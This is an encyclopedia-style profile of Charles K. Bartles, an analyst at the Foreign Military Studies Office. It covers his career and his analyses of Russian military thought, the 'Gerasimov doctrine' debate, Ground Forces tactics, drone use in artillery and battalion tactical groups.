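# Charles K. Bartles: Career and Writings on the Russian Military

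## Training, Army Reserve service and the Foreign Military Studies Office

Charles K. Bartles is an analyst of the Russian armed forces at the Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO), a US Army research office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, that uses unclassified sources to study foreign views of defense and security. Bartles is also a lieutenant colonel in the US Army Reserve and a Russian linguist, which in Army usage means someone who works in the Russian language. Bartles's research covers how Russian and Central Asian militaries organize, modernize and fight, and how they develop their officers and enlisted soldiers. It also covers security assistance, the military aid one country gives another.

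People who read about the Russian military tend to know Bartles from one of two works. *Getting Gerasimov Right* (2015) discusses a February 2013 article about future war by Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff. *The Russian Way of War* (2016), written with Lester Grau, a senior analyst at FMSO, is a reference book on the Russian Ground Forces. Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian military at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, listed that book in *Russia's Path to the High-Tech Battlespace* (2022) among three works that already cover Russian conventional capability and war fighting "more than adequately". McDermott has also worked with Bartles on automated command.

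### Education and the study of map symbols

Bartles earned a BA in Russian at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and an MA in Russian and Eastern European Studies at the University of Kansas, according to an undated profile from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank. The published biographies omit the years of both degrees. Bartles later earned a doctorate from the University of Missouri-Kansas City. The author note in McDermott and Bartles (2020), *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control*, lists Bartles as still a PhD candidate in October 2020. The note to *Defining Russian Military Science* (2021), Bartles's book review for the NATO Defense College, shows that Bartles had the degree by 20 July 2021.

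The dissertation is almost certainly *A Semiotic Approach to Russian Military Map Symbology and Terms* (2021), which is in the University of Missouri's online repository. This is an inference: the year and university system match, and the 2020 author note lists "Russian military cartography and map symbology" among Bartles's research areas.

It covers a narrower subject than the books but helps explain them. A modern Russian military map may combine more than 1,000 symbols with 3,000 Russian terms, many of them acronyms. Some symbols show simple facts, such as a unit's location and equipment. Others, alone or in groups, represent things that are harder to draw, such as a type of maneuver or movement over time. An outsider who knows another army's symbols can easily misread the Russian ones, because Russian forces differ in how they organize themselves and use doctrinal terms.

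The dissertation's remedy draws on semiotics, the study of how signs produce meaning, particularly the work of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. It sorts the symbols and terms into categories in a relational database, so that someone with no Russian can look up a symbol and find what the Russian mapmaker meant by it. The abstract also makes the stronger claim that the sorting itself can reveal "otherwise hidden knowledge" about what the symbols represent. This treats notation as evidence, because if an army has a separate sign for an activity, its officers presumably need to distinguish that activity from others. The sign doesn't show that units can carry out the activity. Bartles's skill with symbols was also useful in practice, and McDermott thanked him for "outstanding input on many of the graphics" in the 2022 book.

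### Ranks and posts

Undated biographies of Bartles are unreliable because think tanks leave them online for years. FPRI's still calls him a major and PhD candidate, which has been wrong since 2021 at the latest. The profile from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London avoids this problem by giving only his job at FMSO.

According to dated biographical notes, Bartles was a major and a space operations officer in the Army Reserve in Colorado Springs, Colorado, in October 2020, and a lieutenant colonel by July 2021. He was therefore probably promoted in the same nine months that he received his doctorate. A year later, McDermott's book carried a foreword by "US Lieutenant Colonel Charles K. Bartles." The most recent biography, from November 2025, accompanies Grau and Bartles's *Urban Combat and Small Unit Urban Tactics* in the *Canadian Army Journal*. It lists him as a lieutenant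 colonel commanding Detachment 6 of the 2100 Military Intelligence Group in Lincoln, Nebraska. Reserve commands rotate, so he may no longer hold that post.

No published biography gives the year Bartles joined FMSO. The office's online library dates its copy of *Getting Gerasimov Right* to 29 December 2015, so he was probably associated with the office by then.

All of these are reserve ranks. According to the 2020 note, Bartles works for FMSO at Fort Leavenworth "as a civilian". Reserve officers normally hold civilian jobs and train part-time with a military unit, with longer periods of active duty when the Army calls them up. Bartles's books and articles for FMSO are therefore the work of a civilian analyst, even where the title page gives his rank.

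Bartles's reserve specialty is space operations, which the Army calls Functional Area 40 (FA40). Functional areas are specialist career fields outside the traditional branches such as infantry and artillery. Space operations officers advise ground commanders on what satellites can do for them, chiefly in communications, navigation, missile warning and imagery, and help them plan for enemy attempts to jam or destroy those services. The work does not necessarily involve Russia.

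Bartles has also deployed to Afghanistan and Iraq and served as a security assistance officer at the US embassies in Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan. The biographies do not date these assignments or describe his duties. Security assistance officers generally manage the US military relationship with the host government. They handle sales and grants of equipment, arrange places for the country's officers at American military schools, and deal regularly with the local defense ministry.

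These embassy posts are the part of Bartles's military career most obviously relevant to his writing. All three countries were Soviet republics, and their armed forces began with Soviet organization, equipment and habits of command. McDermott and Bartles include "discussions with, and observations of, post-Soviet officers" in their evidence for how Russian officers plan a battle, but they do not say where those discussions took place or which of them took part. Central Asia is a reasonable guess for some of the discussions. If so, they call for some caution as evidence, since a Kazakh or Uzbek officer may know the Soviet method well but the current Russian one only at second hand.

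### The office at Fort Leavenworth

FMSO began in 1986 as the Soviet Army Studies Office. The encyclopedia entry *Foreign Military Studies Office* names William Richardson, then head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), as its founder and Bruce Menning as its first director. The office's task was to study the Soviet Army, mainly through Soviet writings, and to share the results with American soldiers in unclassified form. The office's *About FMSO* describes an early staff of academics, expert analysts and foreign area officers, who are Army officers trained in the languages and politics of a region.

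After the Soviet Union collapsed, the office took its present name and extended its research to the rest of the world. By the late 1990s its subjects included peacekeeping, terrorism, insurgency and the drug trade. It says it now studies what foreigners "think they think", especially on topics that others have neglected. Its readers include senior commanders, students at Army schools and units that want a briefing. Much of its work appears in *OE Watch*, a journal of translated foreign press extracts with analysts' commentary.

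In 1999 the office belonged to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, according to *Assessing Emerging Threats Through Open Sources* (Turbiville, Prinslow and Waller, 1999), whose first author was then FMSO's director. By the June 2018 issue of *OE Watch*, it was part of TRADOC's G-2, the command's headquarters intelligence section. TRADOC ran the Army's schools and wrote its doctrine, so the office was in the same command as the people who teach American officers what an opponent might do.

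The Army inactivated TRADOC in a ceremony at Fort Eustis, Virginia, on 26 September 2025, as Borgeson (2025) reported in *Turning the page*. It activated the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) in Austin, Texas, six days later. T2COM combines training soldiers with designing future forces. Borgeson lists three commands under T2COM in *Transformation and Training Command activated* (2025): Recruiting Command, Combined Arms Command, and Futures and Concepts Command. Futures and Concepts Command held its activation ceremony on 12 February 2026, according to the U.S. Army.

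Borgeson does not mention FMSO, and its exact place in the new structure is unclear, but the office survived the reorganization. Issue 7 of *OE Watch*, from 16 September 2025, still carried a TRADOC web address. Issue 9 came out on 31 December with T2COM in its file name, and the journal continued into 2026. Bartles's November 2025 biography also lists FMSO at Fort Leavenworth as his employer.

Bartles's Army affiliation does not make his conclusions official Army positions. The 2021 review carries the usual notice that its opinions are the author's and do not necessarily represent those of the US Army, the NATO Defense College or NATO. The German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies, which published the 2020 study, and the Jamestown Foundation attach similar notices to their publications. *OE Watch* bears the line "Approved for public release", which means that the Army has cleared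 the text for anyone to read, though readers sometimes mistake it for endorsement. An analyst at FMSO can therefore disagree with a prevailing official view of Russia, and readers have reason to judge the analysis by its evidence rather than by the author's affiliation.

### Working from open sources

Open-source research is analysis of published material, such as foreign newspapers, military journals and manuals, rather than secret intelligence. A 1992 directive from the US Director of Central Intelligence formally defined open-source information a little more broadly, as anything a member of the public could lawfully get by asking or looking, plus unclassified material with limited distribution.

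In 1985, when officials in the Army and the Defense Department first discussed building an Army office on such material, some doubted that open Soviet writing on tactics and strategy could offer any insight, because they took it for disinformation. Turbiville and colleagues answer that even an institution determined to keep secrets has to let its members exchange ideas. A large army cannot teach tactics to tens of thousands of officers, or debate a change in doctrine, without writing a great deal down. If it lied to foreigners in those pages, it would also mislead its own officers.

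This argument is strongest for professional journals and training manuals, which are written for colleagues to use in their work, and weaker for newspapers and official statements. Turbiville and colleagues accept that deception remains possible and that analysts have to watch for it. In their account, analysts guard against it by knowing the language, the region and the military subject. Even a slight change of phrasing in a Soviet text could carry meaning, and a reader without that background would miss it.

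Comparing sources is the other safeguard. Alan Tompkins, who helped develop the government's methods and training for this work, imagined the same event described by a journalist, a foreign academic, a local official, a tenth-grader from Wichita, a small religious sect and the Flat Earth Society. A good analyst could still form a balanced picture from their accounts. Tompkins also compared open sources to the outer pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, which form the frame, while some of the inner pieces may exist only in classified files.

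Bartles's 2021 review describes how the method can go wrong with *Voennaya Mysl* (*Military Thought*), the Russian forces' oldest journal of military theory, which has been open to subscribers since 1989 and free online since 2020. Western writers often quote a single article from it as "the Russian view". Bartles objects that a Russian officer writing there no more speaks for the government than an American officer writing in an American journal does. Contributors can disagree widely. One of the reference works under review collects definitions from two decades of the journal and has seven for "strategy". Bartles advises reading the articles together to find the "left and right limits" of Russian opinion.

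McDermott and Bartles had no access to the Russian forces' current regulations, which are classified. They worked from other material, including training books such as *The Artillery Battalion in Battle*, and from contacts with serving and former officers. A manual of that kind shows how a battalion ought to work, but published doctrine cannot show how well a real battalion follows it.

The 2022 invasion of Ukraine then made some of the best sources unavailable. In the foreword to McDermott's book, written during the first campaign, Bartles warned that videos on social media could not show whether a wrecked supply column was typical or an isolated case. Most of the available information came from sources friendly to Ukraine. Russian analysts and bloggers, usually talkative, had gone quiet under laws that threaten long prison terms for discussing military operations. Bartles suggested that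 observers who had overestimated the Russian army after Crimea and Syria were now in danger of underestimating it.

Russia's professional military press kept publishing after the invasion. Two months into the war, the defense ministry's publishing house released an issue of *Armeyskiy Sbornik* (*Army Digest*) with an article on fighting in cities. The article does not name the enemy, but it is plainly Ukrainian. Grau and Bartles note that the article appeared faster than such material usually does, and judge that much of its content probably came from earlier fighting in Chechnya, Syria and eastern Ukraine. It is good evidence of what Russian officers were telling one another in the spring of 2022, but much weaker evidence of how the fighting in Ukrainian cities was actually conducted.

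## Reading Russian sources: OE Watch and the Gerasimov article

Bartles does this kind of reading on a small scale in *OE Watch*, which FMSO has published since 2011. For each item, an analyst picks one or more recent foreign texts, prints extracts in English and adds a signed commentary, usually a few paragraphs long. Each extract comes with its author, original title and date, and a short description of the outlet. *Izvestiya*, for example, is described as "a large-circulation pro-Kremlin daily newspaper". Readers can check the commentary against the translation, but only for the passages the analyst chose to include.

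Bartles writes for the journal but does not appear to have edited it. In October 2016 he was one of four analysts covering Russia and Ukraine, with Grau, Ray Finch and Timothy Thomas. Tom Wilhelm was editor-in-chief, and Finch and Karen Kaya were the editors. Dodge Billingsley had become editor by June 2021. The Foreign Military Studies Office listed Bartles as a contributor in issue 7 of 2022 and again in issue 7 of 2025. In the 2025 issue, Jason Warner was listed as editor-in-chief and Billingsley as editor. Bartles's FPRI and RUSI profiles don't mention an editor's post.

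### What Bartles adds to a translation

In the June 2021 issue of the Foreign Military Studies Office's *OE Watch*, Bartles wrote about loitering munitions, small drones that circle an area until a target appears, then dive into it and explode. Azerbaijan had used them heavily against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh the previous autumn. Bartles compiled extracts from a weekly military newspaper and two Russian defense ministry journals, *Armeyskiy Sbornik* and one on logistics.

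A. Kalistratov writes in *Armeyskiy Sbornik* that a human operator currently finds and identifies the target, decides to attack, orders the dive and, if the munition has no homing head, steers it to the target. He expects onboard artificial intelligence to take over most of this work "in the near future". The munition would fly itself to the area, search for targets, rank them by a set of priorities and attack once it had permission. That permission could come from the operator or from another AI at the command post, so the munition could attack without any person's approval.

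Bartles's commentary omits the AI forecast. He concludes only that, if loitering munitions are the future of warfare, Russian forces are already considering how to sustain their troops. The logistics journal article supports this well enough. It warns that small drones could film or attack a refueling point, and suggests building a defense around an existing air defense command vehicle. But an officer's proposal in a journal doesn't show that supply regiments have the equipment.

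Bartles is more cautious than his source about Russia's use of loitering munitions in Syria. The newspaper's reporter writes that the Russian military is "actively employing" one, the Lancet, there, and describes state television footage that included some computer graphics. Bartles writes only that Russia "may have employed" such a weapon in Syria.

The page layout is less careful. A quotation in large type beside the commentary presents loitering munitions as "a giant step" toward a "bloodless war". In the full extract, Kalistratov seems to be reporting a view from enthusiastic press articles. He accepts it only for local conflicts with small forces and no layered air defense, and he lists weaknesses such as low speed and dependence on a link that an enemy can jam.

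The war in Ukraine is a large one with dense air defenses, yet drones dominate it. Unmanned systems of all kinds now conduct up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A review of prewar analysis of Russian robotics in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine, found that aerial drones had indeed become pivotal. Ground robots have mattered less. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* (2026) describes them as an early-stage technology that Russia uses mainly for logistics and support, including mine clearing. A careful reader of the Russian journals in 2021 could have learned that officers were interested in drones, but would have had trouble telling from Kalistratov how widely the military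 would use them.

Bartles inferred much more in another item from the same issue. *Izvestiya* had reported, from unnamed military sources, that Russia would expand the 20th Motorized Rifle Brigade into a division. Bartles pointed out that the Ground Forces did not seem to be gaining any active-duty soldiers, so the new divisions would have to lack some of their regiments, or other units would have to give up men, or both. He guessed that manning in most units would fall, though probably not below 70 percent, the level generally thought sufficient for standard combat missions. This analysis is the most useful part of the item, since a reader who saw only the translated newspaper extract would have concluded that the Russian army was simply growing. However, the commentary gives no source for the manpower trend or the 70 percent threshold.

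### Getting Gerasimov Right

*Getting Gerasimov Right* applies the same method to a single famous text. Gerasimov's article appeared in the Russian weekly *Military-Industrial Courier* on 27 February 2013, a year before Russia seized Crimea. Most English-speaking readers read it only after that. Edwards writes in *Knowing the enemy* that Robert Coalson, an editor at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, translated it on 21 June 2014. *Military Review*, a US Army journal, reprinted that translation alongside Bartles's essay in its January-February 2016 issue.

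Because of the delay, readers already knew what had happened in Crimea when they read the article. Monaghan (2016) recounts in *The 'War' in Russia's 'Hybrid Warfare'* that some considered it "prophetic", and that many Western commentators relied on it to argue that Russia had developed a new form of hybrid war. That term has no agreed definition, but generally means a mixture of conventional force with irregular and non-military means.

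Bartles starts with Gerasimov's job as chief of the General Staff, Russia's senior military planner, who is responsible for deciding what forces the country will need. That requires foresight, which Russian officers use as a technical term for the part of military science that studies how war is likely to change. An article about the future of war with "foresight" in its title is therefore a routine part of the job. An American reader might take it for a declaration of intent because American generals seldom publish such articles.

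Russian ministries and branches of service lobby for their interests in the press, and Bartles thinks Gerasimov was mainly addressing Russia's own leaders and officers. Galeotti (2018) notes that the newspaper was reprinting a speech, which fits this view.

Bartles mainly argues that Gerasimov was describing how Russian officers believe the United States overthrows governments, while Western readers saw a plan for Russian action. In the older version of this account, the United States picks a target, finds a pretext such as preventing genocide, and attacks. In the newer version, foreign media, social networks and non-governmental organizations first build up a political opposition. Unrest grows, and outside powers may add special forces or private contractors. The government's crackdown provides grounds for sanctions or a no-fly zone. The state then collapses, and peacekeepers may arrive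 to help install a friendlier government. Russian officers explain the "color revolutions" in former Soviet republics and the Arab Spring this way.

Bartles only has to show that Gerasimov and his colleagues believe the story, not that it is true. This is a reasonable way to read the article, but it fits poorly with the point about lobbying, because a general who wants money and influence has a reason to exaggerate the threat. Bartles doesn't explain how to distinguish what the General Staff feared from what it found useful to say.

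Gerasimov also included a diagram showing non-military measures outnumbering military ones by about four to one. The non-military measures include economic sanctions, diplomatic pressure and breaking off diplomatic relations. Bartles thinks this may be the most interesting part of the article. He argues that Western governments regard such measures as ways to avoid war, while Russia regards them as war.

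The ratio is hard to use because Gerasimov gives no method for counting measures, and sanctions and an armored brigade have no common unit. Bartles's interpretation is also too firm, because Russian officers were still arguing about what counted as war. The General Staff and the scientific council of Russia's Security Council discussed the essence of war in 2016, and in a March 2017 article Gerasimov wrote that armed struggle remained war's main feature. It would be safer to say that Russian officers saw sanctions and subversion as part of the same conflict as fighting, but disagreed over whether to call all of it war.

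Bartles concludes from these steps that Gerasimov was explaining his view of the present and future, not proposing a new Russian way of war or a new doctrine. A general's newspaper article does not have the standing of Russia's official Military Doctrine, which the president approves. Bartles also observes that Russian officers used the phrase "hybrid war" mostly when discussing Western writing or accusing the West of waging it against Russia.

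Bartles mentions technology only briefly. He notes that Gerasimov's future looks much like the one American planners expected, with more robots, precision weapons and networked command systems, and less large-scale warfare. Gerasimov had even suggested that a fully robotized unit, able to fight on its own, might soon be possible. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 contradicted the expectation of less large-scale war. Bartles had noticed evidence against it by autumn 2016, when he commented on Kavkaz-2016, an exercise in which Russia rehearsed putting its civilian economy on a war footing. He wrote that the Russian media were full of talk of war, and that they meant large-scale maneuver warfare, not the hybrid war that Westerners kept mentioning.

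### The dispute over a Gerasimov doctrine

Analysts who saw a new way of war had evidence beyond the misread Gerasimov article. In *Russia's New Generation Warfare in Ukraine* (2014), Jānis Bērziņš of Latvia's National Defence Academy drew mainly on two other Russian military writers, Sergey Chekinov and Sergey Bogdanov, who had described a future war that would begin with months of psychological, political and economic pressure before any open attack. Bērziņš argued that the Crimean operation followed this approach and that its planning centered on influencing people's minds. Crimea also looked much like the process Gerasimov had described, with unrest, soldiers without insignia, local militias and a friendly new government. Gerasimov had also urged his audience to outdo foreign armies instead of copying them, and he could have been describing an opponent's method while recommending something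 similar.

In *The Evolving Nature of Russia's Way of War*, Thomas (2019) discusses Gerasimov's article as one of three Russian military articles that had preoccupied Western specialists for the previous four years. This approach is closer to Bartles's rule about reading Russian military writers together. It also shows that critics can't refute the idea of a new Russian way of war by addressing Gerasimov's article alone.

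Other analysts have since rejected the word "doctrine". Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, disowned "Gerasimov doctrine" in 2018, admitting that he had created the term, to his "immense chagrin". He said that no such doctrine existed and that belief in it made the real Russian challenge harder to understand. His retraction carries some weight because he had good reason to defend a phrase that had become famous. After Gerasimov gave another major speech in 2019, the Russian military analyst Dmitry Stefanovich (2019) wrote that there could be no "Gerasimov Doctrine 2.0" because there had never been a first one. He described the new speech as a review of global trends with a few Russian examples, which is very close to how Bartles had classified the 2013 article.

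Michael Kofman, an American analyst of the Russian armed forces, is just as blunt in Riddle's *Russia's Armed Forces Under Gerasimov, the Man Without a Doctrine*. He treats Gerasimov more as a representative of Russian military officialdom than as the author of its main ideas, and credits him with an army that became more mobile, better prepared and more experienced during his tenure. Ofer Fridman, a scholar of Russian strategic thought, is more concerned with the consequences of the mistake. He argues that Western governments forced Russian ideas into Western categories, and so missed what Moscow was telling them and were then surprised by what it did.

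Bartles was right that Gerasimov's article was not a doctrine, and he was among the earlier writers to argue this at length. But writers who reject the label may still use the article to interpret Russia's actions. The Marine Corps Association's *Russian Reflections and Military Renaissance*, for example, agrees that people have wrongly called the article a doctrine, but still uses it to examine what Russia did in 2014.

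### Crimea and the "indirect and asymmetric methods"

*Russia's Military Operation in Crimea*, a 2014 article by Bartles and McDermott, examined the units and equipment Russia had used there. These were mostly elite, quickly deployable forces, such as special forces, airborne troops and naval infantry. They worked in unusually good conditions, with a Russian naval base already on the peninsula and very little armed resistance. Bartles and McDermott concluded that the operation revealed little about the rest of the Russian army. Their argument is more limited than the one about Gerasimov and has better evidence, because it depends on which forces took part rather than on an interpretation of what a general meant.

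Few people heeded the warning. By 2022, Bartles wrote in his foreword to McDermott's book, which also appeared online as the Jamestown Foundation's *How to Evaluate the Modernized Russian Military's Performance in Ukraine*, observers had come to picture a Russian army made up of the "little green men" seen on Crimean streets.

Bartles's companion essay from 2016, *Russia's Indirect and Asymmetric Methods*, presents these methods as the Russian answer to the regime-change campaigns that Gerasimov described. "Indirect and asymmetric methods" is the Russian phrase for offsetting a stronger opponent's advantages instead of matching them, and it covers much of what Western writers call hybrid war. Russian officers may well see the methods as a response to the West, but they would also say so to justify an aggressive operation that they wanted for other reasons. Published military writing is poor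 evidence for telling sincere belief from justification.

Bartles also leaves the link between Gerasimov's article and Russian practice unclear. Kofman suggested a way to connect them in *The Moscow School of Hard Knocks*, published in War on the Rocks. He treats the article, which describes the problem, as the input to Russian strategic thinking, and "new generation warfare", the military's response, as the output. On that view, *Getting Gerasimov Right* explains the input well but covers much less about whether or how the General Staff turned it into plans.

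There is a small sign that the article influenced other officers. Gerasimov wrote in 2013 that new information technology had narrowed the gaps in space, time and information between troops and their headquarters. In December 2020, two authors in the Russian Aerospace Forces' journal made the same point in nearly the same words, in a passage that Bartles selected for the June 2021 *OE Watch*. They may have taken it from Gerasimov, or all three may have been repeating a stock phrase of Russian staff writing.

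## The collaboration with Lester Grau

Lester Grau, Bartles's regular co-author, is FMSO's research director and a retired infantry lieutenant colonel. He fought in Vietnam, was later posted to Moscow, and left the Army in 1992. The author notes in Grau and Bartles's *The Russian Way of War* (2016) list a doctorate in military history and more than forty trips to the Soviet Union and Russia. His books on the Soviet war in Afghanistan include *The Bear Went Over the Mountain* (1996), on Soviet tactics, and *The Other Side of the Mountain* (1998), written with Ali Jalali, on mujahideen tactics. He has also done research with the Russian General Staff's Military History Institute, according to The Washington Institute, an American think tank.

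Bartles and Grau were working together before their better-known publications appeared. Their book on foreign ideas about high-altitude combat, *Mountain Warfare and Other Lofty Problems*, dates from 2011, according to the same author notes, when American troops were fighting in the Afghan mountains. FMSO's library has their October 2015 article on the Terminator-2, an armored vehicle that escorts tanks. The drone article and *The Russian Way of War* came out in 2016, followed by two papers on fire support and command in 2018 and an article on battalion tactical groups in 2022. They also published two articles in the *Canadian Army Journal*, in April 2024 and November 2025.

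Grau and Bartles have not explained who writes what. David Glantz, a historian of the Soviet army and former FMSO director, wrote the foreword to the 2016 book and praised Grau's "seasoned insight" and the "exceptional skills and talent" of Bartles, "a younger hand". In the book's footnotes, passages on combined-arms battalions and the depth of objectives cite essays that Grau wrote in 1989 about the Soviet army. Passages on brigades, drones and robots cite Bartles's *OE Watch* items, some from as early as 2013. A 2019 issue of the U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence's professional journal included an article by Grau on Soviet military thinkers and one by Bartles on current force structure. Grau probably supplied more of the Soviet background and Bartles more of the recent detail, but nothing ties a particular chapter to either man.

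### The Russian Way of War

After Russia annexed Crimea, American readers often saw its army described either as a corrupt conscript force with decrepit Soviet equipment or as an elite force full of special forces. Grau and Bartles wanted to "split the difference" by describing how the Ground Forces organize, fight and modernize. Glantz thought Americans had lacked a comprehensive unclassified account for decades, since a study of the Soviet army that FMSO helped produce in the 1980s.

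The book is about 400 pages long. Grau and Bartles chose not to build it around case studies from Crimea and eastern Ukraine because they expected Russia to fight a sophisticated opponent such as NATO very differently. For tactics, they used a 2005 Russian defense ministry field manual, a 2007 textbook from a technical university in Tambov, a Russian study website and teaching material from military academies. For organization and equipment, they relied heavily on Russian newspapers, news agencies and military journals.

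These are good sources for what Russian officers learn in class. But the tactical chapters cite them in a block at the start of each section, so a reader can't tell which source a particular distance or number came from. The manual and the textbook also predate the reforms that began in 2008 and reorganized the army into brigades. Some of the brigade tactics may therefore be Grau and Bartles's own adaptation of older material.

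The chapter on structure explains those reforms. Under Defense Minister Anatoliy Serdyukov, Russia replaced most divisions with brigades of roughly 3,000 to 4,500 soldiers. It also abolished its "cadre" units, which consisted mostly of officers and would have taken in reservists and conscripts in a general mobilization. The number of large units reputedly fell from 1,890 to 172. The armed forces were short of about 40,000 officers in 2008, but by 2010 they had so many that some lieutenants held sergeants' jobs. By 2016 Russia was bringing back a few divisions, mainly near its western border. A division has more combat power than a brigade but is harder to move across the country by rail, so it is better suited to areas where planners already expect a threat.

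The tactical chapters progress from the squad to the brigade. One of their main examples is a motorized rifle (mechanized infantry) battalion, with a tank company attached, attacking "from the march". Its first objective is an enemy company in prepared positions. The battalion starts well to the rear and spreads out in stages as it gets closer, so that it stays in fast, compact columns for as long as possible.

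| Distance from the enemy's forward positions | What the battalion does |
|---|---|
| 20–40 km | Leaves its assembly area in one column |
| 4–6 km | Splits into company columns, usually 500–800 m apart |
| 1–3 km | Splits into platoon columns, usually 150–300 m apart |
| 800–1,000 m | Platoons spread their vehicles into a line |
| About 400 m | Infantry dismount, if the terrain or antitank fire requires it |

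Artillery opens fire before the battalion leaves its assembly area, and this preparation can last 40 to 50 minutes. It first concentrates on the enemy's forward positions. As the battalion breaks into platoon columns, the artillery begins shifting its fire deeper, and by the time the platoons are in line, shells are falling in a belt that moves slowly ahead of them. Tanks lead, dismounted infantry follow close behind, and the infantry's own vehicles fire in support from up to 400 meters back. A reserve or second echelon of up to a company follows 1.5 to 2 kilometers behind to exploit a success or replace losses. If the attack breaks through, the battalion usually returns to columns and keeps moving.

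Grau and Bartles warn that commanders vary these distances and that no fixed template exists. The scheme still depends on a battalion being able to gather beyond the range of most enemy guns and drive forward without coming under accurate fire, which has become much harder. In their April 2024 article, *The 2S35 Koalitsiya-SV, Robotics and the Future of Russian Artillery Modernization*, Grau and Bartles write that artillery reconnaissance in Ukraine now takes place from the air and from space as well as from the ground. A column of vehicles on a road is easy to find that way.

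The 2016 book is least reliable on new weapons. It puts the usual time from design to serial production at about five years, and gives the T-14 tank and the 2S35 self-propelled howitzer as examples. For the tank, Grau and Bartles relied on an announcement by the head of Rostec, the state corporation for the arms industry, though they added "if this statement is accurate". Their 2024 article undermines both examples. In it they call the T-14 a "limited-production" tank, trace plans for the howitzer back to the early 1990s, and suggest that Russia may have only one battery of the howitzers, still in testing. They had trusted manufacturers and officials too much, which is an easy mistake for analysts who depend on published sources.

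Their predictions about robots were more cautious. They expected Russia to add remote control and automation to existing vehicles step by step, and to use robots first for dangerous jobs such as clearing mines. The Estonian intelligence service described something similar in 2026.

Readers have used the book mostly as a reference. Small Wars Journal's *Online Book* (2017) called it "invaluable", but that was an announcement and reads like publicity, so citations are better evidence. Takács (2021) used the book for the structure of Russian units in *Describing the Major Features of the Russian Battalion*.

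### Drones and the guns

*Integration of Unmanned Aerial Systems within Russian Artillery* (Grau and Bartles, 2016) explains how Russian gunners had begun to use small drones. Grau and Bartles wrote the article for *Fires*, the US Army's artillery journal, and reused much of it in the book. Taiwan's defense ministry has a Chinese translation of the article on its website.

The drones belonged to a company that served the whole brigade, so the artillery had to share them. Usually, a drone operator finds the target, works out its coordinates and passes them to forward observers in an artillery reconnaissance vehicle. The observers relay the coordinates to the battery's fire direction center, where soldiers calculate the settings for the guns. After the battery fires, the drone shows where the shells land, so the operator can report how far off they were and the gunners can adjust. Grau and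 Bartles don't trace how a correction reaches the guns, but it presumably goes through the same chain. The battery commander, who directs the fire, is normally at a forward observation post, while a deputy stays with the guns.

Drones mattered to the Russian army because it had been firing so many shells at targets it couldn't see. Much of the ground where Russia might fight is flat and gives observers few good viewpoints. To "annihilate" an unseen target, Russian gunners calculate how many rounds they need for a 70 to 90 percent chance of destroying a single target, or to destroy an expected 50 to 60 percent of a group. Suppressing a group requires an expected destruction of only 30 percent. A drone overhead could save much of that ammunition. Batteries could also engage separate targets at the same time, ideally with one drone for each, so the supply of drones might limit how many targets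 they could engage.

Grau and Bartles pieced this together from Russian press reports, online videos and an anonymous blogger's theory of how spotting worked. The blogger thought the Orlan-10, a common Russian drone, could locate a target only by comparing it with a known landmark or by flying directly over it. More advanced methods would have required a laser rangefinder or several bearings taken in flight. Grau and Bartles trusted the blogger's account because it matched the videos. The match was reasonable evidence of basic procedure, but it couldn't show how quickly or accurately ordinary batteries worked.

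In the article, Grau and Bartles treat the drone as an aid to artillery, which "remains the all-weather means" of destruction. They wrote that Russia had no armed drones at the time but planned to introduce them. They were right that drones would make artillery more effective, but did not foresee that small drones would do so much of the killing themselves.

In *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age* (2018), Grau and Bartles trace the idea to Soviet planners, who wanted to connect reconnaissance, a command center and precision weapons closely enough to destroy an important target almost as soon as they found it. The planners had one version for long-range missiles and aircraft and another for artillery at tactical range. Cheap drones later supplied the constant observation that the artillery version needed.

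In their 2024 article, Grau and Bartles discussed a proposal by Colonel A. N. Aristarkhov of Russia's Mikhailovskaya artillery academy for a battalion of 24 2S35 howitzers, up from the usual 18 guns, with its own reconnaissance drones and ground robots at both battalion and battery level. They noted that each robotic squad would have only three people, probably including a driver. The other two could hardly steer three drones and three ground vehicles by hand, so Grau and Bartles inferred that the machines would need to be at least partly autonomous. Russia mostly had remote-controlled systems at the time. They presented the battalion as one officer's proposal and did not expect such a reorganization in the middle of the war.

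### Mission command and the battalion tactical group

A battalion tactical group (BTG) is a Russian battalion with tanks, artillery, air defense and other support attached so it can fight as a small combined-arms force. Western analysts took a strong interest in BTGs after Russia sent them into eastern Ukraine in 2014. Some thought a lieutenant colonel commanding such a mixed force must have unusual freedom of action. Grau and Bartles addressed this in *Russia's View of Mission Command of Battalion Tactical Groups*, dated 11 June 2018 by a blog that reposted it (bcvasundhra, 2022). Mission command is the American practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how.

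In a section of the 2016 book on the same question, Grau and Bartles write that a Russian battalion commander chooses from a "menu" of standard tactics and adapts them to the task. Each tactic is simple and rigid, but every unit knows the same ones, so a senior commander can combine them into something complicated without long written orders. A signed map with a few notes in the margin may be enough. The flexibility therefore comes mostly from senior commanders. Grau and Bartles also reject the idea that a BTG practices operational art, which in Russian usage concerns the movement of armies and larger forces. They write that higher headquarters or other parts of the government handled diplomacy, information and economics, a useful correction to the idea that BTG commanders waged hybrid war on their own initiative.

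Their definition of a BTG has been less consistent. In the *Fires* article they described it as a permanent battalion, one per brigade, and expected every tank and motorized rifle battalion to become one eventually. The book calls it an "ad hoc formation", while a footnote cites Russian reports of at least two per brigade or regiment. By 2022 they had settled on "semi-permanent", meaning that the parts of a BTG belong to different units but train together regularly. Changes in Russian practice explain some of these differences, but not the one between the article and the book, which came out in the same year.

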